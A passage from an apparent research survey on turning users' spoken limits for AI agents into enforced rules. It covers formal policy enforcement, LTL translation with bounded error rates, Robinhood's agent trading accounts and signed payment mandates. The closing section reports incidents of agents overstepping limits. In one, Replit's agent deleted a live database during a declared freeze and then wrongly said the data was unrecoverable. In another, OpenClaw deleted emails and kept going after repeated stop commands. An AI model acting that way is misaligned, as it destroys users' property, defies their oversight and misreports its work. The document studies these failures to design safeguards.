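For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was greater when the simulated customers tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of 17 such tasks at the shop without Agent-C, while every model followed them in every task with it. These models date from 2025, and current ones may break fewer rules without Agent-C.

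The 100% scores measure conformance to the formal specification that Kamath and colleagues wrote in Agent-C's language. The researchers also proved that Agent-C allows only actions that keep the agent within that specification, so a lower score would have indicated a software fault. An agent would also score 100% under a specification that allowed everything. The completion rates are more informative about the quality of the rules, because they show that enforcement didn't prevent useful work.

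The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's specification from its English policy. They tested the result with Qwen3-8B and again found 100% conformance and a completion rate of 42.1%, the same as with the handwritten rules. Unlike the handwritten specification, the generated one tended to include checks that rules for other tools already covered.

This result is much better than the 34% that GPT-6 Astra achieved in the Cedar test described earlier, but that test used a solver to check each policy against every possible request, whereas this one followed a single model through one set of tasks. The equal completion rates suggest that the generated rules were no more restrictive in practice than the handwritten ones. This test was less likely to reveal a missing prohibition, because it used only the ordinary tasks, in which customers had no forbidden goal.

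## Translation with a bounded error rate and the option to refuse

Most of the translators described so far return a rule whenever they can produce valid code, and give no figure for how often that rule is wrong. The system in *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) can decline to answer, and its designer sets the highest acceptable error rate in advance. It turns English instructions for a vehicle into software that steers it. Bayat and Jungers did not test it on financial instructions, but a user's loss limit poses the same difficulty because one sentence has several plausible readings.

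### Rules about what happens over time

The vehicle moves around a map with coloured regions. Bayat and Jungers write its instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of moments. At each moment, a basic statement such as "the vehicle is in the blue region" is either true or false. Three operators link the moments:

- G *p* ("globally") means that *p* is true now and at every later moment.
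- F *p* ("finally") means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- *p* U *q* ("until") means that *q* becomes true at some point and *p* is true at every moment before then.

"Never enter the purple region" becomes G(¬purple), "reach blue, then yellow" becomes F(blue ∧ F yellow), and "stay in blue until reaching brown" becomes blue U brown. A vehicle that stays in blue forever violates the last formula because it never reaches brown, though many English speakers would say it had obeyed the instruction.

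A formula stands for the set of all sequences that satisfy it, so formulas can be compared by inclusion, as sets of permitted actions were. One formula implies another if every sequence that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. This logic cannot represent amounts, so other software would have to keep the running total for a spending cap, as with Cedar.

### Joining several readings into one rule

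An invented instruction about money shows why a stricter rule can be the safer mistake. Suppose a user says, "If I'm down 10%, stop buying shares." The user may want the agent to pause while the account is down, or to stop for good once the loss has happened:

- Pause: G(down → ¬buy)
- Stop: G(down → G ¬buy)

The arrow means "if … then". Stop implies Pause, but an agent that starts buying again after the account recovers satisfies only Pause. If the program enforces Stop and the user meant Pause, the agent misses some purchases but never makes one the user ruled out. The opposite mistake lets the agent buy shares against the user's wishes.

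NL2RCtrl uses this asymmetry. For each instruction, it takes the following steps:

1. It asks an LLM for a translation ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. It discards formulas that are malformed, mention unknown regions or can never be true.
3. It groups equivalent formulas, even if they look different.
4. It ranks the groups by how many of the ten answers they contain.
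5. It takes one formula from each of the *k* largest groups and joins them with "and".
6. It searches for a controller, a program that steers the vehicle so that it satisfies the joined rule. If the search succeeds, it issues the controller. Otherwise it abstains.

If six of ten answers to the invented instruction were Pause and four were Stop, *k* = 1 would give Pause. With *k* = 2, the joined rule would be equivalent to Stop.

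Adding a reading never loosens the rule, because any sequence that satisfies *k* + 1 formulas also satisfies the first *k*. So if the joined rule already implied what the user meant, it still does after the system adds another reading. The joined rule can be right even when all ten answers are wrong, for example if some answers include only one of the user's two conditions and the rest include only the other. But if readings conflict, such as when one requires a visit to the blue region and another forbids it, no controller can satisfy them all, and the system abstains.

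### How the system chooses *k*

The designer chooses *k* once, using a calibration set of instructions whose correct formulas are known. For each item *i*, the loss ℓ*ᵢ*(*k*) is 1 if the system issues a controller for a joined rule that doesn't imply the correct formula. It is 0 if the rule implies the formula or the system abstains. With *n* items and a highest acceptable error rate of *α*, the system uses the smallest *k* for which

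(ℓ₁(*k*) + … + ℓ*ₙ*(*k*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

This method is called conformal risk control. Bayat and Jungers used 300 calibration items, so a target of 15% allows a total loss of at most 0.15 × 301 − 1 = 44.15, or 14.7% of the items. The subtracted 1 counts the next, unseen instruction as an error in advance. They take the smallest *k* that passes because larger values lead to more abstentions. If no *k* passes, the system abstains on every request.

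The method works only if the loss never rises as *k* grows. Joining formulas ensures this for the rule itself, but the search for a controller could run out of time at *k* = 2 and succeed at *k* = 3. Bayat and Jungers therefore make the system abstain at *k* = 3 if the search failed at any lower value.

If new instructions come from the same source as the calibration set, the guarantee is

P(the system issues a controller and the vehicle breaks the intended rule) ≤ *α*

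### Error rates and abstentions

The experiment used 4,736 pairs of instructions and formulas, covering 1,126 distinct specifications. Bayat and Jungers calibrated the system on 300 specifications and tested it on the other 826, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the LLM. The baseline was to ask the model once and use its answer. In the table, "wrong" means the rule behind the controller doesn't imply the correct formula, except in the first row, where any difference in meaning counts as wrong. The last column is the first divided by the second.

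| Method | Wrong controllers, as a share of requests | Requests that got a controller | Wrong controllers, as a share of those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single query, judged by equivalence | 34.5% | 88.5% | 39.0% |
| Single query, judged by inclusion | 22.7% | 88.5% | 25.6% |
| NL2RCtrl, target 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% | 25.6% |
| NL2RCtrl, target 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% | 19.0% |
| NL2RCtrl, target 15% (*k* = 3) | 13.5% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
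| NL2RCtrl, target 10% | 0% | 0% | None issued |

More than half of the fall from 34.5% to 13.5% comes from accepting over-restrictive rules as correct. Joining the readings accounts for the other nine percentage points, and it lowered the rate of controllers issued by only four points.

The last column is the relevant one for someone who has just received a controller. With the 15% target, the system issues about 846 controllers per 1,000 requests, and 135 of them, or 16%, are wrong. The guaranteed rate is those 135 divided by all 1,000 requests, including the 154 on which the system abstained. A system that issued controllers for 15% of requests and got every one wrong would therefore still meet the target. However, some of the "wrong" controllers may drive acceptably, because the vehicle can happen to satisfy the intended rule even if the controller's rule doesn't require it.

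The system always abstained at a 10% error target because joining the ten answers cannot add a condition that all of them lack. Joining every reading produced a usable rule that implied the correct formula for 82.2% of instructions, up from 72.6% with the largest group alone. In a preliminary test on 40 instructions, the ten answers fell into only 2.28 groups on average, so there was often little to join. Raising the model's randomness setting from 0.3 to 0.7 made the answers more varied. The joined rule then implied the correct formula in 80% of cases, up from 70%, although individual answers became slightly less accurate. A stronger model might make a 10% target achievable.

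### Whether personal limits meet the conditions

The calibration set needs a correct formula for every instruction. This was easy to arrange for the vehicle because Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, who built the benchmark, generated the formulas first (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, 2026). They turned the formulas into English with fixed templates and had LLMs paraphrase the result, so they knew what each instruction was meant to say. Even so, paraphrasing sometimes changed the meaning. In the general version of the benchmark, people reviewed the paraphrases that every tested model had translated incorrectly, and as a result rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases.

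People state their risk preferences in sentences, and nobody has written down the matching formulas. A firm could interview several hundred clients, show them examples of gains and losses, and record the limit each one agrees to. The guarantee would then bound how often the software disagrees with those records, which may be wrong. A strict error target also requires many records. Because the calculation of the bound adds 1 to the number of errors, a target of 1% requires at least 99 records even if the system makes no mistakes on them, and a target of 0.1% requires 999.

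The other condition is that future requests resemble the calibration set. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, tested a system that uses conformal risk control to accept or reject a single translation instead of joining several. When they calibrated it on instructions of one level of difficulty and tested it on another, the error rate rose as high as 15.1%, against a target of 10%. A filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions lowered the error rate in five of the six combinations but made no difference in the worst one.

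Financial preferences probably change more over time than the difficulty of driving instructions does. In the American survey described earlier, 41% of people changed their answer about risk between 2007 and 2009. A system calibrated in a calm market would be least reliable after a crash, when people may mean something stricter by the same words.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all users. If nine users in ten face an error rate of 10% and the tenth, whose wishes are unusual, faces 60%, the overall rate is 15% and the system would meet a 15% target. Wang and colleagues calibrate each group of instructions separately, which would help if a firm knew who the unusual users were and had enough examples from them.

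Joining readings has another drawback for loss limits, which the vehicle test would not reveal. For the earlier user, who has 10,000 and can't afford to lose more than 10%, an invented set of ten answers might include six that apply the limit at year end, three at any moment, and one under any circumstances. Using the caps calculated earlier, *k* = 1 allows the agent to hold 6,800 in the fund and *k* = 2 allows 5,100. With *k* = 3, a reading that the model gave only once cuts the holding to 1,000. This would count as a success if the user had meant the year-end limit, because any holding within the strict cap is also within the looser one. Neither the error rate nor the abstention rate would show that the user had missed most of the expected gain.

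Abstaining is safer for a parked vehicle than for an agent that already has access to a bank account. If the translator abstains and the agent continues without the limit, the user has less protection than a doubtful rule would have given. The enforcement point would have to block the affected payments until the user clarified the limit.

### Agreement among answers is weak evidence

NL2RCtrl treats the most frequent reading as the most likely one. Wang and colleagues tested how reliable such agreement is by having GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times into a related logic with time limits. They found that 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five answers disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong when they agreed. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since the benchmark gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions.

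So many wrong translations had perfect agreement that no threshold could separate them from the right ones. With agreement alone, the system could not guarantee an error rate below 27%, so at a target of 10% it had to abstain on every instruction. Wang and colleagues added a second signal, for which one LLM translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the instruction. With both signals, the system accepted 34.7% of instructions at the 10% target. That acceptance rate is far too low for a convenient service, but GPT-5.2 got almost half of these translations wrong to begin with.

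### Asking about a scenario

A system that is unsure could also ask the user. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a formula one piece at a time. At each step, it finds a set of pieces that is likely to include the right one. If the set has more than one piece, it consults a second LLM, and if that doesn't settle the choice, it asks the user. In one comparison, the second LLM cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The method reached success rates such as 99% on new robot instructions. It depends on the same two conditions as NL2RCtrl, and also on the user being able to choose correctly between pieces of a formula.

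Most people would find a concrete scenario easier to judge. For the instruction about buying shares, an agent could ask, "Your account falls 10% in March and recovers in June. May I buy shares in July?" A yes rules out Stop and a no rules out Pause. The same approach works for vehicles. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." A vehicle that drives through A and reaches B in eight seconds satisfies the sentence if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, and breaks it otherwise.

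*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a tool that finds such scenarios automatically. An LLM splits a requirement into parts and proposes several readings of each in a restricted form of English with exact meanings. The tool then looks for a short sequence of events that about half of the remaining readings allow, so that the user eliminates about half of them by either accepting or rejecting it. For example, an aviation requirement that the system shall "latch an autopilot pullup" doesn't specify when the manoeuvre starts or how long it lasts. ARTEMIS found nine readings of this phrase and needed three questions to narrow them to one.

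Mendoza and colleagues tested the tool on 218 real requirements from fields such as aviation and medical ventilators. It never needed more than 11 questions, whereas an earlier method that compares readings in pairs needed up to 93. The restricted English also improved the translations. In ten attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.57 times as likely as with the best earlier method to produce at least one translation that matched a reading experts considered plausible.

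These figures come from favourable conditions. A program played the user and answered every question according to an expert's formula. If a real user answered each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of 11 correct answers in a row would be only 57%. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the list of readings for this test, because the questions can only select a reading from that list and the LLM had failed to produce a plausible one for 14.2% of the requirements, even after 1,000 attempts.

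A personal limit would usually need fewer questions because it has fewer parts. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a coding product that already asks software developers questions of this kind. It uses an LLM and a solver to find requirements with several plausible meanings, then offers the developer two options. The developer can also let an LLM choose, but that would defeat the purpose for a risk preference, because the LLM's choice would add no information about the user.

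### Translating the rule back into English

Round-trip checking tests a translation for errors without the user's help or a known correct answer. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had an LLM turn a legal rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, and turn that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, an LLM diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong, and the system repaired it.

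The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Before repairs, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. Repairs raised this to between 78.9% and 85.7%. GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosis and nearly always attributed errors to the first translation. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors, agreement reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

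Rules that pass the agreement check can still be inaccurate, though. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and judged the two unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the agreeing rules, but that model is unreliable on legal text. In a small human check, one of the researchers found 13 of 14 agreeing formulas faithful, as well as 8 of 11 that disagreed. Refusing every rule that failed the agreement check would therefore discard many good ones.

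The method also misses an omission that appears in both formulas. Suppose an LLM turns "no more than 500 a month" into a rule against any single payment above 500. An accurate back-translation would be "No payment may be above 500", which translates into the same rule. Because the two formulas match, the method doesn't detect that the monthly limit is missing.

Comparing the two English sentences would reveal this error. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate the formal rule into English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't repeat what the rule was supposed to mean, and a second model to compare the translation with the requirement. The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, mostly from mathematics, in four formal languages. Its accuracy on faithful pairs and its accuracy on unfaithful pairs averaged 87.9%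 to 93.1%, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and had no further guidance. Part of the gain came from better instructions, and in a related test the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge. Many of the unfaithful pairs were also made by altering correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

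The user can make the same comparison. In the interface that Bayat and colleagues built for the vehicle, fixed grammar rules turn each formula back into English, and the user has to approve the sentence before the system builds a controller. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how well people notice mistakes this way. A user who reads "No payment may be above 500" might notice that "a month" is missing. But a back-translation can't reveal what the original sentence left open. "No more than 500 a month" can come back unchanged, and it will still be unclear whether the limit covers the electricity bill.

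## Robinhood's agent accounts and signed payment mandates

Consumer products mostly avoid having to translate a user's stated risk preferences into limits. They offer a few ready-made settings that software enforces and leave the agent to handle anything else the user says. The American brokerage Robinhood offers both an investment account and a payment card for AI agents, so its products cover limits on both losses and spending.

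Robinhood (2026) opened its platform on 27 May to agents that customers bring from other companies, such as Claude or ChatGPT. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. The Information reported that customers were largely using the accounts to experiment. In late September, Robinhood added its own agents. Robinhood later counted about 200,000 customers with agent accounts, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists.

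### What Robinhood checks

An outside agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other companies' software. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money in it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account. But it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

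Robinhood's server receives the agent's orders, so that is where a limit can be enforced. If a customer tells Claude "nothing speculative" and Claude then tries to buy 20 shares of a company, the server receives the order but not the customer's instruction. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools, which let an agent look up accounts and prices, and simulate, place or cancel an order. None of them stores a preference or checks an order against one.

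Robinhood does restrict the kinds of orders agents can place. At launch, agents could place only long orders for shares, so they could buy shares and sell the ones they held, but not bet on a price falling. In November, Finder reported that agents could also trade options and cryptocurrency. They still can't trade futures or event contracts (bets on whether something will happen), combine several options in one order, or transfer, stake or lend cryptocurrency.

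Trade approvals make an agent wait for the customer to confirm each order. Robinhood turns them on by default for its own agents. For outside agents, Finder reports that the setting was still rolling out in November and that some customers didn't have it. Those customers can tell the agent to ask first, but that instruction is only part of the prompt. Interactive Brokers, a rival, took a stricter approach with a similar tool in May, requiring the customer to review every order, according to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*.

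The in-house agents have one more control, a limit that customers can set on how much the agent trades at a time. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes this limit and reports that customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. If the limit is a cap on each order, it has the same weakness as the rule "no payment above 500". With a cap of $200 and a deposit of $5,000, the agent can place 25 orders and put the whole deposit into one company.

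Approvals will also matter less once agents trade on a schedule. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent research and trade continuously, including overnight. Customers who want overnight trading would have to turn approvals off or be awake to confirm the orders.

### What the card checks

The payment card has a real spending limit. The agent gets a virtual card number that is separate from the customer's main card and that the customer can delete at any time. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the customer can either approve each purchase or let the agent buy freely up to a monthly limit, which is required when approvals are off. Fortune (2026) also mentions optional alerts for purchases above a chosen amount.

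This design avoids several faults of the spending caps described earlier. The limit belongs to the card instead of a session, so a new conversation doesn't reset it, and it applies in any shop that charges the card. But it can't limit purchases charged to another card that the shop has on file. Robinhood's support page doesn't specify whether the monthly limit follows the calendar month or the billing cycle, or how refunds affect it.

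The card enforces much less of what the customer asks for. In one of Robinhood's examples, a customer tells an agent to buy a durable dog toy with a five-star rating for no more than $30. Robinhood's server supplies the card number once the agent reaches the checkout, but it doesn't browse or choose products. If the monthly limit is $500, a $90 toy is within it. Meeting the price, rating and durability requirements depends on the agent, unless the customer has chosen to approve each purchase and notices the price.

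The table sorts some preferences by what enforces them. It assumes that the customer has turned approvals off, except in the last row.

| What the user might say | What the platform enforces | What only the prompt carries |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't lose more than $1,000" | The deposit, if it is $1,000 and the agent can't borrow or bet on falls | The whole limit, if the deposit is larger |
| "Don't lose more than 10% of what I gave you" | Nothing | All of it |
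| "No more than 20% in one company" | Nothing | All of it |
| "Nothing speculative" | No futures, event contracts or multi-part options orders | Everything else, including single options, cryptocurrency and risky shares |
| "Spend at most $500 a month" | The card's monthly limit | Purchases on any other card |
| "At most $30 for the dog toy" | Only the monthly limit | The $30 |
| "Don't look at my other accounts" | The card agent sees only its own card, but a connected trading agent can read every account | All of it, for trading |
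| "Ask me before you buy" | Approvals, for the card and the in-house agents | All of it, for outside agents without the setting |

The platform enforces the user's preferences about how much money the agent can reach and, roughly, which kinds of product it can buy. It relies on the agent to follow preferences about the mix of investments, even though some would be easy to check. Robinhood's server has a record of the account's holdings, so it could refuse an order that would put more than 20% of the account in one company.

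### The deposit as a loss limit

A separate account is arguably the most faithful loss limit available to an ordinary user. It works like the hard floor described earlier. If the user with 10,000 who can't afford to lose more than 10% deposits 1,000 in the agent's account and keeps the other 9,000 in cash, the agent can't lose more than 1,000, whatever it does.

The account's value is its cash plus the value of its holdings. If the agent can't borrow, the cash never falls below zero. If it can hold only things it has bought outright, no holding is ever worth less than zero. The account's value therefore can't fall below zero, so the loss can't exceed the deposit. A program can't normally enforce a limit on losses, but here the broker only has to check each order against these two restrictions.

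Of the loss limits in these cases, the deposit depends on the fewest conditions. It doesn't require an estimate of volatility or, as a stop-loss order does, a buyer at the right moment. It holds even if the model misunderstands, an attacker plants a hidden instruction, or the agent places simultaneous orders, provided the broker reserves the cash for each order. The deposit caps both the loss at year end and the loss at any moment, so the user doesn't have to choose which one to limit.

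The deposit also caps total spending when the user's instruction doesn't. In one of its sample prompts, Robinhood tells the agent to buy $100 of an invented share, ROAR, whenever its price drops by at least 2% in a day. If the price falls 2% on each of 30 trading days, the agent will have invested $3,000 and lost about $730. Many users who give that instruction won't have thought about the total. With $1,000 in the account, the agent runs out of money after ten purchases.

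Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* states the same idea: "Do not deposit more than you are prepared to lose." This is a pre-release version for employees testing the in-house agent, so customers' terms may differ, but the advice suits both groups.

### How an account can lose more than the deposit

The guarantee fails if the agent can borrow. The employee agreement allows testers to open the agent's account as a margin account, in which the broker lends money against the investments, and warns that they could lose more than they put in. Suppose a user deposits $1,000, and the agent borrows another $1,000 and buys $2,000 of one share. If the share falls 60% overnight, the holding is worth $800 but the user still owes $1,000, so the user has lost the deposit and is $200 in debt. If the agent's holdings are worth *L* times the deposit, a fall of 1/*L* wipes out the deposit, so at twice the deposit,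 any fall of more than 50% creates a debt.

Short positions break the guarantee in a different way, because the loss has no upper limit. To bet that a stock will fall, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and has to buy them back later. If the agent sells ten borrowed shares at $100 each and the price jumps to $250, it needs $2,500 to replace shares it sold for $1,000, a loss of $1,500.

The deposit limits losses on some options trades but not others. Someone who buys an option can lose only its price, but someone who sells a call option without owning the shares can lose an unlimited amount. Finder writes that agents can place "long equities, options and crypto orders". If "long" applies to all three, agents can only buy options, and the customer can't lose more than the deposit. If it applies only to equities, whether the deposit limits losses depends on which options Robinhood lets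 the account sell.

The guarantee may also disappear as brokers let agents trade more kinds of investments. Robinhood's launch announcement listed futures among the products to come, and Finder reports that Webull, another broker, already lets agents trade them. Futures traders put down only a fraction of a contract's value and can lose more than they put down. A customer who chose an amount when agents could buy only shares might not realise that adding futures had changed what the amount guarantees.

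Taxes can exceed the deposit even without borrowing. Suppose the agent turns $1,000 into $6,000 by December, sells everything, and loses the whole $6,000 in January. At a tax rate of 24%, the user owes $1,200 on the $5,000 gain, and American rules let the January loss reduce only later tax bills. Until then, the user is down $2,200, which is the deposit plus the tax. The agent can also jeopardize a tax deduction by buying a fund that the user has just sold at a loss in another account, since the purchase can trigger the wash-sale rule that caused trouble for Wealthfront. An outside agent can read the other account and could avoid this, but Robinhood's description doesn't mention any requirement to check.

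Robinhood also charges by usage for the agent's AI model, except for one of the cheaper OpenAI models, which is free until the end of 2026, according to Roberts. Executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but the charges may be significant for a $1,000 account whose agent does research all night.

### What the deposit leaves out

The larger problem is that most people don't think of a deposit as the amount they are willing to lose. A user who deposits $5,000 and writes "don't lose more than 10%" wants a limit of $500. The platform enforces a limit of $5,000, and the $500 limit exists only in the prompt. To enforce it, the user would have to deposit only $500, which would leave the agent very little to invest. The account comes close to what users want only if they are willing to lose the whole deposit.

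The deposit doesn't limit the drawdown either. If $1,000 grows to $3,000 and then falls to $500, the user has lost $500 of the original money, but the account is $2,500 below its peak. The user could protect gains by moving them back to the main account, but has to remember to do it.

Topping up the account raises the possible loss. A user who replaces a lost $1,000 three months in a row has lost $3,000, even though the account worked correctly each time. The tools Robinhood listed in June don't let an agent move money into its account, but an agent could still recommend another deposit, and the customer's judgement would then be the only limit.

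The deposit also doesn't protect the other 9,000, which could fall at the same time if the user holds shares similar to the agent's. Robinhood gives the agent enough information to notice this overlap but doesn't require the agent to act on it.

Disconnecting the agent is a weaker safeguard than it seems. It stops new orders but, according to the employee agreement, doesn't cancel orders the agent has already submitted. It also doesn't sell anything, so a customer who disconnects the agent during a crash keeps the falling shares and no longer has an agent to sell them.

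A cautious investor might do better with a product that has less freedom to act on its own. Finder suggests Composer, a tool from the finance company SoFi that carries out strategies the customer has reviewed in advance. A fixed strategy can include a limit on concentration, which Robinhood's controls lack. The investor still has to decide what "nothing speculative" means when choosing the strategy.

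### Who is responsible when the agent misunderstands

Robinhood's disclosures explicitly put the risk on the customer, as LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes. The launch announcement warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and that customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place. Robinhood also says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The employee agreement makes testers solely responsible for deciding whether an investment suits them.

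The card's terms leave more room for argument. They make the customer solely responsible for transactions made "pursuant to such instructions", meaning the instructions given to the agent. If the customer allowed $30 and the agent spent $90, it isn't obvious that the agent bought the toy pursuant to those instructions. Robinhood promises in its announcement that its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. That should be possible for the in-house agents, whose conversations Robinhood logged during testing. Conversations with an outside agent take place on another company's systems, and Robinhood doesn't explain how its staff would see them.

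According to Roberts, Robinhood also holds that hosting agents is not financial advice. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable. If Robinhood is right, the suitability duties that apply to advisers and to brokers' recommendations mostly don't apply here. The argument is easier to make for an agent the customer brings than for one Robinhood offers in its own app. In the employee agreement, Robinhood calls the in-house agent a "first-party experience" but attributes its output to the company that supplies the language model.

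Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Actual authority is what the permissions allow, and intended authority is what the user meant. An agent that trades in the wrong account exceeds its actual authority, but one that puts a cautious user's whole deposit into one cryptocurrency may exceed only its intended authority, and no permission check will stop it. Ruppert was writing about brokers' own use of agents, and the article creates no new rules for them or for customers' agents.

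FINRA went further in its oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. It suggested that firms give agents narrow access and keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. It also recommended detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Robinhood's products are designed to give agents access to trading and payments. There is no legal conflict, because FINRA's list consists of suggestions, but retail customers can take a risk with agents that the regulator advises firms to avoid.

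In a letter dated 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and asked for written answers by 31 July. One question was whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, position limits, order-size limits and trade approvals. Robinhood has funding limits and, for some agents, order-size limits and trade approvals. The table above doesn't include position limits, which cap how much an account may hold in one investment.

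The lawmakers also asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They worried that a model without the right context could misjudge a person's risk tolerance or need for cash. Another concern was herding, in which many agents with similar training buy or sell at the same time. A deposit limits each customer's losses from herding but does not prevent it.

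As of 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no published SEC reply to the letter (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). It is unclear whether the SEC has replied since. The letter predates the in-house agents, so its questions treat the agent as a third party's tool.

### What a signed mandate adds

When a customer and a shop disagree about a purchase, the shop usually can't see what the customer told the agent. Signed mandates are meant to give everyone involved the same record. A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the signer approved a document and that nobody has changed it since.

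Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its first version treats purchases differently depending on whether the user is present, though later versions may have changed this. If the user is present, the shop signs a cart that lists the items and the price, and the user signs it too, which leaves little to interpret. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, and the agent shops within its terms.

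The intent mandate has a few fields that a program can check and a plain-language description that the shopping agent writes and the user confirms. Suppose a user asks for returnable waterproof hiking boots for under $150, from either of two shops, by Friday.

| Part of the instruction | Where the first version of AP2 records it | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two shops | List of permitted merchants | Yes |
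| By Friday | Expiry time | Yes |
| Only if returnable | Refund requirement | Yes |
| Waterproof hiking boots | Description, or a list of product codes | Only with product codes |
| Under $150 | Description | No |

The price limit, which matters most to many users, is therefore only in the free text. A returnable pair of boots bought from a permitted shop on Thursday for $190 satisfies every field, even though the description mentions $150. A person who reads the description will see the mistake, and an LLM might too, but the check then depends on interpreting English again. The signature doesn't prevent the error, but it lets the user prove afterwards that the mandate mentioned $150. A separate field for the maximum price would let a program refuse the purchase.

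A mandate's description can also conflict with its fields. If the description includes "returnable" but the agent has left the refund requirement off, the user has signed both, and the signature doesn't show which one they meant. A program will follow the field, so the user's intent is changed without their noticing. A safer design would generate the description from the fields by fixed rules, as the vehicle interface in the previous section did, so that the user reads exactly what the programs will check. Before signing, the user could then see that anything that didn't fit into a field was missing from the description.

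Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and announced in March 2026, also aims to create a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity, their instructions and the agent's purchase. Each party sees only the part of the record it needs, so a shop can check an order without learning everything the user told the agent. This protects privacy, but it also means a party can't notice when its part conflicts with the rest.

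Neither kind of signature keeps a running total by itself. If a mandate allows one pair of boots and the agent presents it to both shops within the same minute, the signature is valid at each. Both could then accept the order unless they share a record of used mandates. A monthly budget has the same problem on a larger scale. The card issuer can enforce the budget more easily because it must approve every charge to the card, whichever shop sends it and whatever the mandate permits.

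## Limits that existed only in the conversation

Most of a user's instructions to an agent, unlike a deposit or a monthly card limit, exist only as text in a conversation. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, none involving a hacker, an agent destroyed or gave away something valuable because no software outside the model stopped it.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a "code and action freeze". The agent's instructions also included "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports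 that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent seems to have ignored the freeze, since no account suggests that the instruction had dropped out of the conversation. In his post about the deletion, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin also complained that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The agent said it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. It also told Lemkin that the data was gone forever, but he then restored it with Replit's rollback feature, as Vanlightly describes.

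Prohibitions, such as loss limits and spending caps, may be especially fragile in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* tested 12 models in 4,416 trials. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that following a rule that requires an action leaves examples in the conversation for the model to imitate, while following a prohibition leaves none. Nobody has shown that compliance decayed this way in Lemkin's case.

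A rule that blocked every change to the live database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion. The simplest version is a read-only database login. Replit's later fixes included separating databases, according to Geeks Around Globe.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and for weeks it worked well on a small test inbox. In February 2026, she connected it to her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

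Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, it could not have revealed this problem. Her explanation is plausible because Wang and colleagues' email experiment, described at the start and modelled on her case, produced the same failure. But it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop in new messages.

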